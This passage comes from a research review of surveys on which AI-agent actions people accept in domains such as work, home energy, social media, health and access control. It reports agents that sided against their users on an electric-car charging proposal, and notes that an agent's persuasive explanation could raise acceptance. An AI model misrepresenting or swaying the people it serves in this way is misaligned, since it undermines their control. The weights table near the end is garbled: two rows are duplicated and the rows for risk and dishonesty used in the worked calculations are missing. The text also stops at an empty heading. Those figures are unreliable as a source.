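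The agent's job and situation also mattered more than its physical form. Averaged over the four situations, the chatbot, the most popular type, scored only about 0.08 above the remotely operated robot, the least popular. This comparison may understate the importance of form, because respondents were told to assume the agent was competent, which removed one reason to prefer one type over another. Most respondents had also never used a robot.

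The reason for the differences between situations is less clear. Higher stakes did not have a consistent effect. The agent with the higher-stakes job was more popular at home but slightly less popular in the hospital. One possible reason is that the fall alarm monitors someone else, whereas the hospital agent monitors the respondent's own emotions. The study cannot test this because its stories differ in several ways at once.

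### Health advice and human jobs

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people about ten uses of AI. Five concerned personal health, and in the other five an AI took over a human job. They randomly assigned each person to one of these two sets. For each use, respondents said whether the technology should be developed and whether they would use it. The first question comes close to measuring acceptability, and the second measures what people want for themselves. Some of the systems only give advice, so not all are agents.

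Mun and colleagues scored each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as −1. The table converts their averages into the percentage who said yes.

| Use of AI | Should be developed | Would use |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised nutrition tips | 93% | 85% |
| Healthier food alternatives | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of personal health information | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |
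| *Average, personal health* | *84%* | *75%* |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| *Average, human jobs* | *59%* | *59%* |

Support for developing the technology is 25 percentage points higher for AI in personal health than for AI in human jobs, but it varies by 45 points among the jobs alone. More people approved of an AI IT specialist than of AI medical advice, so a developer who knew only the difference between the two groups would get this comparison wrong.

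The gap between health and work also depends on how researchers define them. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, physical health and the workplace were almost tied, and both were below average. Its workplace tasks included sorting one's own receipts, whereas Mun and colleagues described an AI doing a person's whole job. The health uses in Mun and colleagues' study were mostly tips for the respondent. Respondents can judge such tips mainly by their own benefit, but when judging an AI teacher they have to consider children and teachers too.

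For all five health uses, more people supported developing the technology than would use it, which matches the gap between support and personal use that Mathur and colleagues found. For four of the five jobs, however, slightly more people would use the AI than thought it should be developed. Some may object to replacing a lawyer but still use the cheaper service once it exists. A developer who measured acceptability by willingness to use an agent could therefore underestimate it in one domain and overestimate it in another.

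### Why did one robot study find differences and another find none?

In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 people in Sweden what mental abilities they would want a robot to have. Each person considered one of six robots (surgical, military, cleaning, companion, educational or customer service) and rated 12 abilities from 0 to 100. Six abilities concerned agency, such as planning and reasoning, and six concerned experience, such as feeling happiness or pain.

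In all six domains, people wanted the robots to have more agency than experience, so this order transferred. The levels were also similar, with two exceptions. Desired agency averaged 58.5 for the cleaning robot and between 68.9 and 75.6 for the other five. Desired experience averaged 41.6 for the companion robot and between 24.9 and 28.6 for the other five. These differences are clear, but the domain explained only about 6% to 8% of the variation in answers.

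Nääs and colleagues contrast their result with that of *What Kind of Mind Do I Want in My Robot?* (Malle and Thapa Magar, 2017), a two-page paper on developing a measure of the mental abilities people want in robots. According to Nääs and colleagues, the paper found that people generally wanted logical robots without emotions, and that preferences did not differ between domestic, nursing and military robots.

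The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different robots. The earlier comparison did not include a companion robot, and without theirs, Nääs and colleagues would have found almost no difference in desired experience. Their closest match to nursing and military robots was the pairing of surgical and military robots, whose scores for desired agency differed by only one point.

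That leaves the household robot as the only real conflict, perhaps because the studies described different jobs. A "domestic" robot could cook, carry things or look after someone, while the one in the Swedish study only cleaned. People may see less need for planning and reasoning in a machine that cleans floors. Nääs and colleagues suggest that responsibility matters less for a cleaning robot because its mistakes are less serious, but they did not test this.

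Sample size is another possible reason. With about 45 people per robot, Nääs and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 12 points, so a study with smaller groups could have missed even the 16-point gap between the cleaning and surgical robots. The studies may also have measured slightly different things, because Nääs and colleagues chose their 12 abilities from a model published in 2023.

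The simplest explanation is that the studies chose different robots, which accounts for most of the conflict without assuming that either study made a mistake. If so, a survey of domains can find large differences or none, depending on whether it includes an unusual case such as a companion robot. Both studies are only indirect evidence about AI agents, because wanting a robot to be able to plan is different from letting it carry out a plan without asking.

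### Differences within work

Acceptance can vary more within a single domain than between the averages of different domains. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The question was almost the same as the one Wheeler and colleagues used later. Before answering, workers considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job.

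The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Two work tasks can therefore differ by two points or more, which is over twice the gap between travel and mental health in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. Some of this spread is due to chance, so the true differences between tasks are probably smaller. Each task had at most about eight ratings on average, and a few unusually keen or reluctant workers could change its score considerably.

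People typically wanted a similar level of automation at work in the two surveys. Wheeler and colleagues' workplace average of 1.96 corresponds to 2.96 on the scale from 1 to 5. In Shao and colleagues' survey, just over half of the tasks averaged 3 or less, so the median task was also close to the midpoint. This agreement is encouraging because the surveys were about a year apart and covered different tasks.

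Both surveys also found reluctance to automate creative work. According to the Stanford SALT Lab's website, which presents the results of Shao and colleagues, only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media received positive ratings. This figure pools many tasks, so it is less vulnerable to chance than any single task's score. Creative work had the second-lowest average in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. That survey covered personal projects such as writing stories and designing games, so the reluctance does not seem limited to people who fear losing their jobs.

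Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need. In 45.2% of occupations, the most common answer was an equal partnership. This resembles the mix of help and independent action that people described to Wheeler and colleagues, but the answers may reflect more than preference. A worker may say a task needs her involvement because she enjoys it, or because she thinks AI would do it badly. Agents have improved considerably since the survey ended in May 2025, so answers based on AI's ability may have changed more than those based on enjoyment.

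Developers could not have learned these preferences from data on which workers already used AI. Shao and colleagues compared their results with usage records from December 2024 and January 2025 for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. This share may be low because some of these occupations employ few people, or because a chatbot could not do the tasks their workers most wanted to hand over.

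## What do people accept in energy, social media, health support and access control?

Acceptance varies so much within a domain that a developer deciding whether an agent may slow a car's charging or answer a friend's message needs to know which actions people accept in that domain and under what conditions.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* comes close to covering all four settings with the same question. It used 65 requests that a user might make of a personal assistant, across eight domains including smart homes, social life, and health and fitness. To fulfil a request, the assistant had to share data with tools such as Instagram, a lighting controller or a hospital booking service. Every question was about who may see a piece of information, so the whole study concerns access control, the fourth setting. Each participant decided on 20 requests.

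| Domain | Always share | Ask again next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 43.4% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 49.1% | 9.3% |
| Social | 30.4% | 61.5% | 8.1% |
| *Finance, for comparison* | *22.2%* | *60.9%* | *16.9%* |
| *All eight domains* | *33.8%* | *55.5%* | *10.7%* |

The middle column combines "yes, but ask me next time" with "no, but ask me next time".

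Permanent refusals were about equally rare in health, smart homes and social life. The three settings differed mainly in how often people gave lasting permission. When a hospital booking tool needed data, 54.0% of answers allowed it always and 33.9% allowed it once. For Instagram, the figures were 26.2% and 52.5%. An agent that treated a one-time approval as permanent would therefore exceed its permission more often on social media than in health.

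The type of request probably explains why health ranked highest of the three, even though mental health came last in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. The requests were practical, they came from the user, and the data went to a service that needed it. Nobody had to judge an agent that told a relative about missed medicine. Participants had also just answered questions about privacy, which the researchers included to make them more careful, so they may share more freely in everyday life. The study covers only data sharing, so evidence about other actions has to come from research on each setting.

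### Home energy and outside control

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Michael Fell worked with 12 UK residents to build agents that could represent them in decisions about household energy. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey about their values, home and circumstances. In an interview of about an hour, each person then corrected their description, answered questions about energy and compared their answers with the agent's.

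At first, all 12 participants wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission. Some expected to allow it more independence as they came to trust it. But part of the agent's appeal was that it would save them work. One woman, who found energy tariffs baffling, was "quite happy to let AI go ahead and find the best". Fell expects some bad recommendations to get through because people who find the subject tedious may not check the advice closely.

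Participants also cared who supplied the agent, and were wary of one from an energy company with its own interests. One man at first opposed automated control of his appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised that he objected to control by a third party, and would rather manage his own usage "with smart controls". On this view, he would accept a wash at 3 a.m. if his own agent scheduled it, but not if his supplier did. But this is one man's opinion, and the agent may have helped to form it, since Fell found that participants sometimes preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match.

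A follow-up survey included a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable generation was low. People who opposed it worried that their car would not be charged when they needed it, sometimes urgently. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents relied on general values and the benefits to the grid. Preferences about one part of home energy did not predict preferences about another. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but they had not seen its answers to the follow-up survey.

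Small changes can also matter more to some households than to others. One participant with a health condition pointed out that an agent unaware of it might suggest turning down the heating, which "could be a problem".

In *EnergyBridge*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 584 responses from people deciding whether to authorise plans for a virtual power plant, which pools many homes to cut or shift their electricity use when the grid needs it. Each respondent played an assigned role, such as a carer or a cautious person with an irregular routine. They judged three plans for the same event in Tianjin, China, without knowing which system had produced each one.

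Respondents authorised the plan from a conventional controller 25.7% of the time, the plan from an existing AI assistant 45.2% of the time, and the plan from the researchers' own agent 72.1% of the time. The researchers' agent draws on a questionnaire, the household's calendar and feedback on earlier plans. Its plan was authorised more often than the AI assistant's in all six roles. Acceptance varied by 46 percentage points within home energy, even though the event and the need for permission stayed the same.

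Acceptance of a plan may depend as much on the explanation that comes with it as on its content. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues had a language model play the households and kept the physical plan the same. Simulated acceptance was 77.1% with the full system, but 37.1% when a generic explanation replaced the personalised one. The simulator's acceptance rates for the three plans had differed from the human rates by about five points on average, but the researchers did not test the explanations on people. If people responded the same way, a high acceptance rate could reflect a persuasive agent rather than a good plan.

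Respondents were also imagining someone else's household, and refusing a plan had no downside because the home would keep its ordinary settings. Every plan required approval, so the study can't show how people would react to an agent that acted without it.

### Social media: speaking for someone or as them

An agent speaks for someone when it openly passes on a message as their assistant, as in "Maya's assistant here: she can't come on Friday". It speaks as someone when the message appears to be their own, as in "Sorry, can't make Friday!", posted from Maya's account in her usual style.

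For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about "clones", agents that learn from a person's data to speak as that person. Fourteen participants considered what it would be like to own a clone. The other 18, who were friends of six of these owners, considered what it would be like to interact with one. The researchers showed participants illustrated ideas for what a clone could do, and the friends also chatted for five minutes with an imitation of the person they knew.

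At least 10 of the 14 owners liked the idea of a clone that reacted to friends' posts or introduced them to new contacts. But at least six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased to receive such attention, because it would suggest that the owner wasn't putting effort into the relationship. One said it could affect whether she wanted to continue the relationship. A survey that only asked people to imagine owning a clone would miss this objection.

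Asking the owner to approve each "like" with a tap would not remove the friend's objection, because the gesture would still have taken almost no effort. Household approval resolves much of what worries people about agents in home energy, but on social media the person who approves an action is often not the person who minds it.

Owners often did not want a clone to post about trending topics they knew little about, because the post could misstate their opinions and would stay visible to everyone they knew. They also doubted that a clone would know how to adjust its tone. It might address a new colleague like a childhood friend, so many wanted to supervise it. They were more comfortable with help on material they had written themselves, such as adapting one post for several platforms.

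Every owner would take responsibility for their clone's mistake and try to put it right, although they typically thought its developers shared the blame. But friends said they usually wouldn't mention a minor mistake, especially to someone they didn't know well, so an owner might never learn of it. In one chat, a clone gave *The Room* as the worst film its owner had ever watched. Her friend knew she had never seen it, but a new acquaintance would probably have believed the answer.

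These findings come from interviews with people aged 19 to 34 about imagined products. The counts include only the people who raised each point, so they don't measure how common each view is.

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 US participants to judge messages that revealed private information. They randomly assigned some participants to judge messages that a person sent, and others to judge the same messages sent automatically on that person's behalf by their AI assistant. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or, if the message was about someone else, the person it described.

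For each situation, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of a message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. In one situation, the least revealing version read "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version named Emily, the park where she jogs and the place where she attended a support meeting.

Overall, participants were not significantly less willing to accept messages from an assistant than from a person. But using an assistant made them stricter about identifying details. Recipients were 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept a message that fully identified the sender and revealed the sender's own information. When the message was about someone else, the drop was 13 to 15 points, and recipients were 14 to 16 points more likely to accept detailed messages that did not identify anyone.

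The people described in the messages showed no significant change, perhaps because they care more about the information getting out than about who sends it. The results for each role come from an exploratory analysis and need confirmation. All the situations came from a collection of privacy violations, so people would probably accept more in ordinary messages.

In 72% of the judgements about a situation, participants accepted some versions of it and rejected others. The question "May an agent tell a friend?" is therefore too broad, because the answer depends on how much the agent tells and whether it names anyone.

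### Health support: bookings, advice and feelings

In health, people seem to distinguish between routine tasks and medical decisions. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people from the US and India discussed what agents should do. They supported using agents for repetitive or lower-risk tasks but were cautious about complex, high-risk medical ones. This fits the permission study, in which nearly nine in ten answers allowed a hospital booking tool to receive the data it needed. Acceptance may depend more on how risky a task is than on whether it is related to health.

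The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on a survey of more than a thousand people in several world regions. Around eight in ten preferred an AI that asks before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes it slower. Those settings included medical suggestions, money and family logistics, so the figure does not show whether people are stricter about medicine. Respondents also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo, which is possible for an appointment but may not be for a treatment.

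People may also want an AI adviser to do less than a human expert. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* describes a study by Wiesenfeld and Nov on health and finance advice. People preferred an AI to give them the options and let them choose, but wanted a human expert to add a recommendation. A chatbot can easily work this way, but an agent that arranges treatment would have to stop and let the patient choose.

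An agent that monitors people may also misunderstand what it observes. In comments to Mathur and colleagues, one respondent doubted that AI agents could accurately detect people's emotions, and another feared that an agent in healthcare would misread a situation and respond wrongly. Such doubts may help explain why people were less keen on an agent that reported their own distress than on one that reported a parent's fall, since a fall is easier to verify than a feeling. The comments do not show how many people share these doubts.

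Sometimes an agent cannot ask first because the patient is unable to answer. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) studies this in advance care planning, where people decide what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Fifteen participants trained an agent to make these decisions for them, including whether to give them CPR, an attempt to restart the heart. Each considered five scenarios that differed in factors such as the patient's prognosis and chances of living independently.

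Participants attributed 57 of their 75 decisions to details of the scenario. One said that "minute nuances" could change the choice from one round to the next, and some edited the preferences they had given the agent as they went along. A single instruction for or against CPR would therefore have been a poor guide to what these people wanted. For decisions this serious, a preference may not transfer even between two situations in which the agent would do the same thing.

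In emotional support, unlike administrative help, the conversation is itself the service. *Affective Conversational Agents* reports a survey of 745 people about AI that can perceive, respond to and simulate emotions. Across 32 scenarios, emotional support was among the uses for which people most wanted these skills. Yet in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted the least automation in mental health and also trusted AI least there.

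These results are compatible, because someone may think that an agent offering comfort should recognise distress and still prefer to talk to a friend. One of Mathur and colleagues' respondents feared that people would come to rely on AI rather than each other for emotional support. Making the agent better would not remove this concern and might increase it.

### Access control: files and doors

The permission study also found that people's decisions about sharing data depended partly on how sensitive the data was and whether they thought the task required it. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, but were comfortable sharing the details of meetings. When participants and researchers agreed that the task required the data, participants shared it 88.9% of the time. They still shared it 37.6% of the time when both thought it was not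 required.

Within a single domain, people's answers can vary with the sensitivity of the data. For travel, 43.9% of answers gave the assistant lasting permission to access a calendar, but only 17.8% did so for a cloud drive, where it would find documents such as passport scans. A single default for travel would ignore this difference.

General worries about a domain were a less reliable guide to the permissions people gave. People who named travel as a privacy concern gave lasting permission there in 20.3% of cases, compared with 36.0% for all participants. But people with privacy concerns about smart homes or social life gave lasting permission in those domains slightly more often than average. An agent that asked users whether they worried about privacy on social media could therefore wrongly infer that those who said yes would be less willing to give lasting permission.

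No participant shared exactly the data the tasks required, and sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. An agent that learned from these decisions would reproduce what people allowed, including permissions they might regret if they understood that the tool did not need the data.

A model using a person's earlier answers and those of similar people predicted that person's decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. For the quarter or so of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%. Without any earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, which rose to 77.7% with answers to one to four requests.

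People allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so a rule that always allowed it would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the model without a person's history. The test also excluded every "ask me next time", which was the most common answer. The model can help predict a firm yes or no, but the test does not show whether it can predict when a person would want to decide for themselves.

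The model made different mistakes in different domains. In social life, it allowed 23.3% of the requests that people had refused, the highest rate in any domain. In smart homes, it refused 23.8% of the requests that people had allowed. A wrong refusal may only mean an extra question about the lights, but a wrong approval on social media could send private information to someone who shouldn't have it.

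High accuracy here doesn't show that preferences transfer to a new domain, because when the model was tested on a new request, it could use the same person's answers to other requests in the same domain. The model was right only 49.0% of the time for one participant, who usually shared data in smart homes, travel and health but refused in social life, finance and shopping. The researchers suspect that it carried permissive answers into the domains where this person was strict, and strict answers into the others.

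The evidence on physical entry is less direct. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) describes how people reacted to scenarios about smart-home cameras. Participants did not unanimously like or dislike any scenario, and some had mixed feelings about a single scenario when they considered it from different people's points of view. They weighed privacy alongside concerns such as physical safety, property and fairness. An agent that controls a door would probably raise similar conflicts, since a resident may want easy deliveries while a neighbour wants fewer strangers in the building.

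One of Mathur and colleagues' respondents found human-controlled robots inside homes "a bit of scary" and would not consent to that kind of access. The respondent thought the same largely applied to autonomous AI. But a camera watches people and a robot enters their home, whereas a door agent decides whether somebody else may come in. Evidence about cameras and home robots therefore doesn't show whether people would accept an agent that gives a courier a pass to the lobby.

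### The four settings compared

In all four settings, there is some evidence that people want an agent to ask before it acts, at least when the action is important or new. This preference may therefore transfer, although the studies did not give the same choice to the same people. The person who gives permission is usually the one the action affects in home energy, but often not on social media or in access control.

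The table sets out these differences. The columns on mistakes and third parties are based mainly on what the actions involve, because the studies did not systematically measure either. An asterisk in the last column marks thin evidence, meaning a small interview study, a second-hand report or research on a related technology.

| Setting | Who bears a mistake? | Can it be undone? | Are third parties affected? | What did people accept? |
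|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy | The household | Usually, but not if someone has already gone without heat or a charged car | Other members of the household | Advice, and action with permission*; between 26% and 72% authorised a plan, depending on the system, when playing an assigned role |
| Social media | The owner, the recipient and anyone the message describes | Only partly, because people may have read the message | Almost always | Owners accepted automated reactions and introductions*, but some friends objected*; recipients accepted an assistant's messages less often when these identified someone |
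| Health support | Mainly the patient | Often for a booking, but not always for treatment or a disclosure | Sometimes, such as relatives and staff | Routine tasks and sharing data for a booking; options without a recommendation*; action in high-stakes matters after asking |
| Access control: files | The person whose data it is | Access can end, but the recipient may already have read the data | Often, if the file describes someone else | Sharing data that a task needs, often on condition that the agent asks again next time |
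| Access control: doors | The people inside and the owners of property there | A pass can be cancelled, but not what a visitor has already done | Almost always in a shared building | Mixed reactions to home cameras*, with only indirect evidence about entry* |

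## Do the same considerations carry the same weight in every domain?

People can accept an AI agent's behaviour more in some domains than in others even if they apply the same rule in all of them. If the rule is the same, a developer could learn how much weight people give to deception, for example, in one domain and use that weight in another.

### General considerations or local norms?

One view is that people judge every use of AI by a few general considerations, such as how risky, useful or honest it seems. On this view, the domain affects ratings only by changing the levels of these qualities. Medicine may involve more risk than laundry, for example, but the same amount of risk lowers the rating equally in both.

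Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, suggests that the same consideration can carry different weight in different domains. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that the theory defines privacy as the flow of information that is appropriate under the norms of each social context. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), judging a flow means looking at the people involved, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes between them. For example, a doctor may tell a pharmacist that a patient has stopped taking a medicine but may not tell the patient's employer.

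*Beyond Disclosure* applies this to AI systems that remember earlier conversations. A user might tell an assistant about an illness to get health advice, and the assistant might later use that information in a context with different norms, such as a job application. The assistant obtained the information legitimately, but that doesn't settle whether it should use it there.

The theory is mainly about information, but *Countering Privacy Nihilism* describes privacy norms as a subset of the contextual norms that govern behaviour in general. If that is right, homes, clinics and offices may also have their own norms about what an agent may buy, cancel or unlock.

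The two views make different predictions. Suppose one agent tells a user's sister that the user missed a dose of medicine, another tells a user's colleague that the user missed a meeting, and people find the two messages equally risky, useful and honest. If people apply only general considerations, they should find both messages equally acceptable. If contextual integrity is right, they may still reject the message about the medicine, because it breaks a norm about medical information and offices have no such norm about meetings. An intermediate possibility is that people care about the same things in every domain but give them different weights.

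*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) uses a factorial survey in which people read stories about someone receiving their ChatGPT conversations. The stories vary in seven features, including the recipient's role, the purpose, the content and whether the user consented. If consent mattered far more for one kind of recipient than for another, a single weight for consent would not fit both.

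Contextual integrity helps a developer less with a new domain. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* accepts that not every possible flow of information has a norm, so it may be indeterminate whether a particular flow is appropriate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents can work in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. Researchers disagree about whether to revise the theory, supplement it or replace it.

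Critics also object that the theory favours the status quo. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that a theory based on established norms cannot show that an established practice violates privacy. This is a serious problem for judging whether a practice is right, but a smaller one for predicting survey answers, since people's judgements may favour established practices too.

### One hundred uses of AI

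Earlier work gave some support to the idea that the same general considerations apply across domains. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) used micro scenarios to ask 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do or be within ten years. Across the 71 statements, average perceived risk and benefit explained about 96% of the variation in how positively people rated them on average, and benefit counted for more than risk.

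A single equation predicted average ratings well for very different uses of AI. On a scale from −100 to +100, it gives about +14 for AI that carries out medical diagnoses (the actual average was +16), −18 for AI that creates valuable art (−16) and −50 for AI that administers justice (−43). But rating something as "useful" is close to rating it as "positive", so such predictions are easier to make. Brauner and colleagues asked whether the trade-off between risk and benefit is universal or depends on context, but they did not estimate it separately for each domain.

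Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked about acceptability more directly, surveying 589 people in the US on 100 ways to use or treat AI. Forty were personal uses, such as letting AI answer social messages, and 40 were organisational uses, such as letting AI decide whom to hire. The other 20 were ways to treat AI, such as thanking it or lying to it.

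Each participant saw 12 items. For each one, they ticked whichever of five qualities they saw in it: risk, benefit to someone, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. They then rated each item's acceptability from 1 to 7. About 70 people judged each item, and the researchers used the share who ticked each quality to predict the item's average rating.

To test the predictions, they left out one item at a time, estimated the weights from the other 99, and predicted the missing item's rating. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability. With only risk and benefit, the figure fell to 69.6%, so the other three qualities improved the predictions a good deal.

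This is strong evidence that one set of weights can predict average ratings well across domains. Using different weights for each domain could explain at most the remaining 8.6% of the variance in those averages, and some of that is probably chance. But differences between items accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so even a model that predicted every average perfectly would be much less accurate at predicting what one person accepts.

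### Similar reasons with different weights

Eriksson and colleagues also estimated the weights separately for the three groups of items. Each weight in the table is how much the average rating would change if everyone, rather than no one, ticked that quality. An asterisk marks weights that were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| | Personal uses | Organisational uses | Treatment of AI |
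|---|---|---|---|
| Rating if nobody ticks anything | 3.90 | 5.92 | 6.44 |
| Benefit | +2.72 | +1.05* | +0.26* |
| Benefit | +2.72 | +1.05* | +0.26* |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.11* | −0.99 | −0.81* |

Every quality counts in the same direction in all three groups, but its weight differs. Benefit matters most for personal uses, while dishonesty counts against a use about twice as much in organisations as in private life. The researchers did not report a test of whether the weights differ between groups, and with only 40 uses in each of the two larger groups, some differences may be due to chance.

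To see what the weights imply, imagine an agent that answers messages in someone's name. Suppose 20% of people find it risky, 80% beneficial, 50% dishonest and 20% unnatural, and 30% think it reduces accountability. If it answers a person's private messages, the predicted rating is

3.90 − (1.04 × 0.2) + (2.72 × 0.8) − (1.16 × 0.5) − (1.59 × 0.2) − (0.11 × 0.3) ≈ 4.9

If it answers an organisation's messages, the prediction is

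5.92 − (1.64 × 0.2) + (1.05 × 0.8) − (2.27 × 0.5) − (2.62 × 0.2) − (0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 4.5

The gap comes from dishonesty. If nobody found the agent dishonest, the predictions would be 5.5 and 5.6.

Different weights can also change which design people prefer. Suppose a second version says openly that it is an assistant, and only 10% of people find it dishonest, but only 50% find it beneficial, perhaps because friends and customers reply less warmly. The prediction for private messages falls from 4.9 to 4.6, while that for an organisation rises from 4.5 to 5.1. People would therefore prefer the version that passes for its owner for private messages, but the open version for an organisation, even though they value benefit and dislike dishonesty in both.

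Eriksson and colleagues never left out a whole domain. When they predicted the rating for AI dietary advice, for instance, the other 99 items still included AI medical advice. Their published averages allow a rough version of the stricter test, applying the weights from organisational uses to personal ones. For the 35 least accepted of the 40 personal uses, the predictions are off by about a third of a point on average, compared with about 0.8 if all 35 were given the same middling score.

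The weights therefore transferred fairly well between two broad domains, but the remaining errors can matter. For example, organisational weights predict a rating of 4.5 for relying on AI for dietary advice without a health professional, on the acceptable side of the scale, but the actual rating was 3.8, just on the unacceptable side. It is also unclear whether weights would transfer as well between narrower domains, such as home energy and health support.

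### Norms may shape what people perceive

These predictions may look better than they are because the same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability. Someone who dislikes a use of AI may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues therefore averaged the perceptions of people who found an item acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, giving the two groups equal weight. With these averages, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variance instead of 91.4%.

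The lower figure probably understates the strength of the relationship. Hardly anyone finds it acceptable for AI to make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, so half of the adjusted measure for that item depends on very few people. The true strength probably lies between the two figures.

Of the findings on the five qualities, the one on benefit is the least secure. Across the items, people who accept a use and people who reject it had strongly correlated perceptions of risk (0.69) but not of benefit (0.20), so they seem to disagree about which uses are beneficial. Benefit also differed most in weight between personal and organisational uses, so that difference needs to be confirmed with a better measure.

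A more basic difficulty is that a domain's norms can affect the perceptions themselves. Only 3% of people thought it dishonest to use AI to decide where to live, but 61% thought it dishonest to use AI to choose a thesis topic. AI makes a choice for someone in both cases, but the answers differ, presumably because universities expect students to do their own work and nobody expects a home buyer to choose without help.

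Contextual integrity could therefore be right about where people's judgements come from even if one equation predicts them well. A local norm would make people see an action as dishonest, and dishonesty would then lower the action's rating by a similar amount in every domain. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people use "a universal psychological toolkit", but their results do not rule out this explanation.

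The method also needs people's perceptions of the new case. A developer who assumed that people see choosing a thesis topic as just as honest as choosing a home would overestimate its rating by about 0.7 points. Asking people which qualities they see in the new use is safer, but a developer running that survey could simply ask how acceptable the use is. The weights are therefore more useful for explaining a low rating and choosing what to change than for avoiding a survey.

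The ticks also show how many people see a risk, but not how large they think it is. The same share of people, 94%, ticked "risky" for a car with no human on board and for AI decisions about nuclear weapons. Risk had a larger weight for organisational uses than for personal ones, but that may only be because organisations can do more damage, in which case people could be applying one rule to risks of different sizes.

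### Medicine, finance and education

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, estimated how much weight people give to ethical principles from their choices instead of their ratings. The discrete choice experiment included 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person imagined one setting: medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank loan application, or education. They then chose 11 times between two AI systems, each described by four of 11 principles, such as privacy, fairness or avoiding harm.

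Privacy had the largest weight overall, followed by fairness and transparency, while sustainability and solidarity had the smallest. Carroll and colleagues describe the weights as broadly consistent across the three settings, with some notable exceptions. Avoiding harm was the clearest exception. Its weight was 0.144 overall, but 0.150 higher in medicine and 0.093 lower in finance.

By the choice formula, a system designed to avoid harm has about a 57% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal one in medicine, but only 51% in finance and 52% in education. Fairness matters more in finance, where it raises the chance to 57%, than in education, where it raises it to 53%.

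Careless answers are unlikely to explain these differences because they shrink all the weights alike, whereas fairness had nearly six times the weight of avoiding harm in finance and almost the same weight in education. People seem to have had different priorities in the two domains, although the exact ratio in finance is uncertain because the weight of avoiding harm there was so close to zero.

The statistical evidence that the weights differ between settings is not entirely clear. An overall test showed that the model fitted better when the weights could vary, but it let them vary by country and by setting at the same time, so much of the improvement may come from differences between countries. Participants in China, for example, gave much less weight than average to privacy and avoiding harm. The simpler model, with one set of weights for everyone, scored better on the BIC, a measure that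 penalises complicated models heavily.

The separate results for avoiding harm in medicine and finance, and for fairness in finance, are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for education is weaker. With 11 principles and three settings, there were 33 possible exceptions, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

The averages may also hide a small group with strong views. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants by their pattern of choices and found a "safety conscious" group of about 8%. For someone in this group, avoiding harm raises a system's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 89%. The largest group, 47% of participants, gave no clear weight to any principle except responsibility.

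The safety-conscious group made up an estimated 17% of participants in medicine and 4% in finance. Avoiding harm may therefore carry more weight on average in medicine mainly because more people there care intensely about it, rather than because everyone cares slightly more. A developer who saw only the average of 57% might conclude that safety is a minor selling point in medicine, even though it nearly decides the choice for about one person in six.

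Carroll and colleagues described each principle in the same words in every setting. For example, avoiding harm always included avoiding "any harm, even unintentional". But participants may have imagined a wrong diagnosis in medicine and a refused loan in finance. Someone who cares about harm strictly in proportion to its size would then give the principle more weight in medicine, even without following a norm specific to medicine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask participants how much harm they had in mind.

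### Control over money and dates

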